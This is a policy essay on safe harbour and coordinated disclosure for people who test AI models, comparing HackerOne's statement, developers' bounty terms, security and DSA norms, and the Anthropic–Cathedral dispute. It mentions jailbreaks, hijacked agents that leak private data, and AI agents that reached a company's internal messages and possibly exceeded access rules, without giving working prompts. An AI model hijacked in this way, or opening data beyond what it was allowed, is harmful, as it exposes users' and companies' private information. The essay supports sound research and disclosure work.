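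*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), another paper led by Longpre, deals with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw in an AI system. It recommends standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

A system shared by AI companies would be useful because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Anthropic currently asks people who find a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately. A researcher who tests five companies' models must follow five sets of rules, and one company's promise of safe harbour does not bind the other four.

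#### HackerOne's safe harbour

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes for other companies, launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026), a standard text that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue researchers or report them. The company also promises that if someone else takes legal action against them, it will make their good faith known on request.

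The statement covers tests for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". This is broad enough for most research on bias or deception, but a test of whether a model can break into a mock network might not count, because the developer may have intended the model to have that ability. The research must also mainly promote the safety of the system or "those who use" it. A study that mainly protects job applicants from a biased hiring tool might not qualify, because the applicants aren't the tool's users.

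HackerOne's statement protects researchers' accounts less than the 2024 proposal does. It exempts researchers from the terms, which removes the usual reason for a suspension, but it doesn't expressly forbid suspensions or provide an appeal.

HackerOne advises in its guidance that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. HackerOne also advises against withdrawing protection retroactively. These are good rules, but they aren't in the short statement that companies adopt, so a researcher might have trouble holding a company to them.

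Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour statement, whereas its older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default for new programmes. Once a company has enabled the AI version, it can't turn it off without going through HackerOne, which makes a sudden withdrawal less likely.

### What developers have promised

In its announcement, HackerOne didn't name any adopters of the AI safe harbour. It did name Anthropic as a customer, but the fields for both HackerOne safe harbours are blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bug bounty policy. This suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic had adopted neither.

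Most developers use their own wording instead. In the table below, the entries on legal promises at Google, Meta and Cohere come from the 2024 survey, and the entries on rewards at Google and Meta come from the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025).

| Developer | Legal promise | Does the promise cover model behaviour? | Rewards for flaws in models |
|---|---|---|---|
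| OpenAI | Safe harbour for research that follows its bounty rules (2024 wording) | Yes | Hijacked agents and some other misuse; jailbreaks only in private programmes |
| Anthropic | No legal action if Anthropic considers the research to be in good faith (May 2026) | No | Universal jailbreaks that reveal information on biological threats, by application |
| Google | Protection for security research | No | Prompt attacks, extraction of training data and some other flaws, but not jailbreaks |
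| Meta | Protection for security research, at Meta's discretion | No | Privacy and security flaws only |
| Cohere | No explicit promise | Cohere allows adversarial testing | Not covered by the comparison |
| xAI | None in its public security instructions (February 2026) | No | Safety reports go to a separate email address |

OpenAI's wording is the broadest. In a July 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks but promised safe harbour for "model issues research" that followed the rules. It also said those rules took precedence over other agreements. If OpenAI has kept that clause, researchers could cite it against the newer ban on unsolicited safety testing. OpenAI might reply that a specific ban in a later policy should prevail, so relying on the older text without asking first would be risky.

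In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty for safety problems. It pays for reports of problems such as attacks in which someone's text takes over another user's agent and makes it leak private information. According to SecurityWeek, the programme follows the same rules as the security bounty, with some additions. It also accepts reports on ways to evade account bans, but not ordinary jailbreaks.

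Anthropic's promise is narrower. Its bug bounty policy excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, and it protects researchers only if they acted in good faith "in our sole determination". The 2024 proposal would abolish this kind of clause. Anthropic generally presumes good faith when researchers follow its rules. The promise concerns legal action but doesn't mention accounts.

Researchers can get permission to look for the most serious jailbreaks, but they have to give up some freedom to publish. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's bounty for biological risks also requires an application and a nondisclosure agreement.

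xAI offers less. Its security instructions tell participants in its bounty programme that they take part at their own risk, and limit what they can recover from the company to $200.

Developers that signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code, including xAI, have promised broader protection that covers action against researchers' accounts as well as lawsuits. This protection probably applies only to evaluators the developers admit under Measure 3.5.

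### What computer security can teach

The proposals borrow heavily from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. Much of security practice carries over to AI. In both fields, it makes sense to ban extortion and to require researchers to delete other people's data.

The rule that researchers should do no more than necessary to prove a flaw is harder to apply to AI models. Anthropic's bug bounty has such a rule, and it works well for ordinary software, where a single break-in proves that the flaw exists. But a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, so an evaluator needs to test it repeatedly to learn how often it fails.

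OpenAI's safety bounty requires an attack on an agent to work at least half the time. If an attack works in five of ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, at the 95% confidence level. Fifty successes in 100 attempts narrow the range to about 40% to 60%. A safe harbour for AI researchers therefore has to let them repeat an attack many times after it has first worked.

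Disclosure deadlines are also difficult to set. According to OpenAI's bounty rules, safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". If researchers had to wait for a fix, they might never publish. A fixed period avoids this, though the flaw may still be exploitable when the period ends.

Anthropic's own practice on disclosure deadlines is inconsistent. People who report a flaw to its bug bounty may not disclose it until they receive written confirmation, and the policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. When Anthropic finds flaws in other organisations' software, it sets a deadline for disclosure. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) shortens that deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. According to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz,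 2026), the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. If criminals can use AI to find them quickly, a long delay before disclosure protects users less than it used to. But 30 days may not be right for every jailbreak, because retraining a model may take longer than patching a program.

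### What the Digital Services Act can teach

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead has researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data from a very large online platform or search engine. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also study systemic risks in the EU, or the measures against them, and make their results available free of charge.

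If researchers qualify, the regulator tells the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator then decides whether to accept those changes.

According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers believe that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its access programmes. A public authority with published criteria would solve the problem of favouritism because it could choose researchers without considering whether the company likes their work. The duty to publish would also be an improvement on bounties with nondisclosure agreements.

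Other features of Article 40 fit AI testing less well. A platform can hand over a data set once, but a test takes place on the developer's servers, where filters and account bans can interrupt it at any time. A right to test would therefore need rules on safeguards and accounts, which Article 40 doesn't contain. The procedure could also take so long that the developer replaces the model before the test begins.

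Access by application also excludes people outside research organisations. This is a bigger disadvantage for AI than for social media, where outsiders can look at public posts. Longpre and colleagues point out that the leading models usually require an account and that their answers aren't public, so developers have more control over who can study them.

The two approaches could work together. Vetting by a regulator makes sense for deep access, such as access to helpful-only versions of a model. A safe harbour, with the researcher's conduct judged afterwards, is better for ordinary accounts, where the researcher can see only what any customer can.

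### Objections and replies

#### Cover for misuse

In the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose, protection depends on conduct. People who break the law or ignore the disclosure policy lose it, so a developer can still take action against them, including a criminal who claims to be a researcher to get instructions for a nerve agent.

A developer gives up little protection by promising not to sue honest researchers, because someone planning a poison attack is unlikely to worry about a claim for breach of contract. Promising to keep researchers' accounts open is riskier. An account holder could collect dangerous instructions before being found to have acted in bad faith, and the developer could not get those instructions back. Developers should therefore be able to require advance approval for the most dangerous tests, but not for studies such as whether a chatbot flatters its users.

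#### The cost of vetting

Under a safe harbour, someone has to check who is a real researcher. Anthropic was already receiving about 280 ban appeals a day in late 2025, and a safe harbour would give every banned user a reason to claim to be a researcher.

Universities and nonprofits could take over some of this work, but they would need staff and money for it. Another proposal is for researchers to register their projects in advance. If an account is suspended, a reviewer could then compare its prompts with the registered plan, which should be much quicker than judging an explanation given afterwards.

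#### Dangerous findings

A method for getting bioweapon instructions from a model could still work after 90 days. The 2024 proposal requires researchers to keep details secret if publishing them would be illegal, but publishing a jailbreak is often legal.

Researchers can reduce the danger by publishing an attack's success rate but withholding the prompts, as the academic in the fraud example did. Other researchers then can't repeat the test, so a trusted third party would have to hold the full method and let qualified people check it. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group quoted in the 2024 paper, thinks computer security's norms on repair time and retaliation should "eventually" apply to reports of misaligned AI.

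#### Promises bind only the company that makes them

HackerOne's statement expressly doesn't bind third parties. If a researcher tests a shop's chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model, a promise from OpenAI not to sue doesn't stop the shop from suing.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a partial solution in its bug bounty. Before it shares details of a report with another affected company, it gets that company to commit not to take legal action against the researcher. It shares the researcher's name only with their written permission. AI developers could do the same for reports that affect companies using their models.

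Criminal law is a harder limit, because a company can't authorise a crime. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to give clear guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for tests in which a model may generate illegal content. The Justice Department's 2022 policy on prosecutions is a start, but Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

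### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, Anthropic and the security start-up Cathedral disagreed about whether a test had followed the rules for good-faith research. The test concerned Anthropic's business systems, not a model, but a similar dispute could easily arise over a jailbreak.

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT software in under 12 hours. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also reports that they got in through third-party business software.

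Both sides appealed to the norms of security research. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with best practice. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the findings' significance for national security and hadn't disclosed all its testing. It also accused Cathedral of breaking its bug bounty rules, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the agents had gained limited access to its systems but said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and cut off access the same day.

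Chowdhary describes the test as part of Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme, but it's still unclear whether Cathedral stayed within the rules. Anthropic's bug bounty policy prohibits researchers from accessing communications or data except inadvertently. Reading internal messages is hard to reconcile with this, although Cathedral could argue that it needed a small sample to prove the flaw. AI agents make the question harder because an agent may open hundreds of files before a person looks at any of them, and the policy doesn't specify whether that would be inadvertent.

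The February 2025 version of Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes systems that a third party owns or operates, even if they have an Anthropic web address. If a supplier ran the HR software on its own servers, Cathedral may have needed the supplier's permission as well, and Anthropic's promise wouldn't protect Cathedral from a lawsuit by the supplier.

Under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic decides whether Cathedral acted in good faith. If the two disagreed, HackerOne's guidance would have them refer to best practices, but Cathedral already claims to have followed those. An independent reviewer could learn more by comparing the agents' logs with Cathedral's report, because the logs should show which files the agents opened and whether Cathedral left any tests out of the report.
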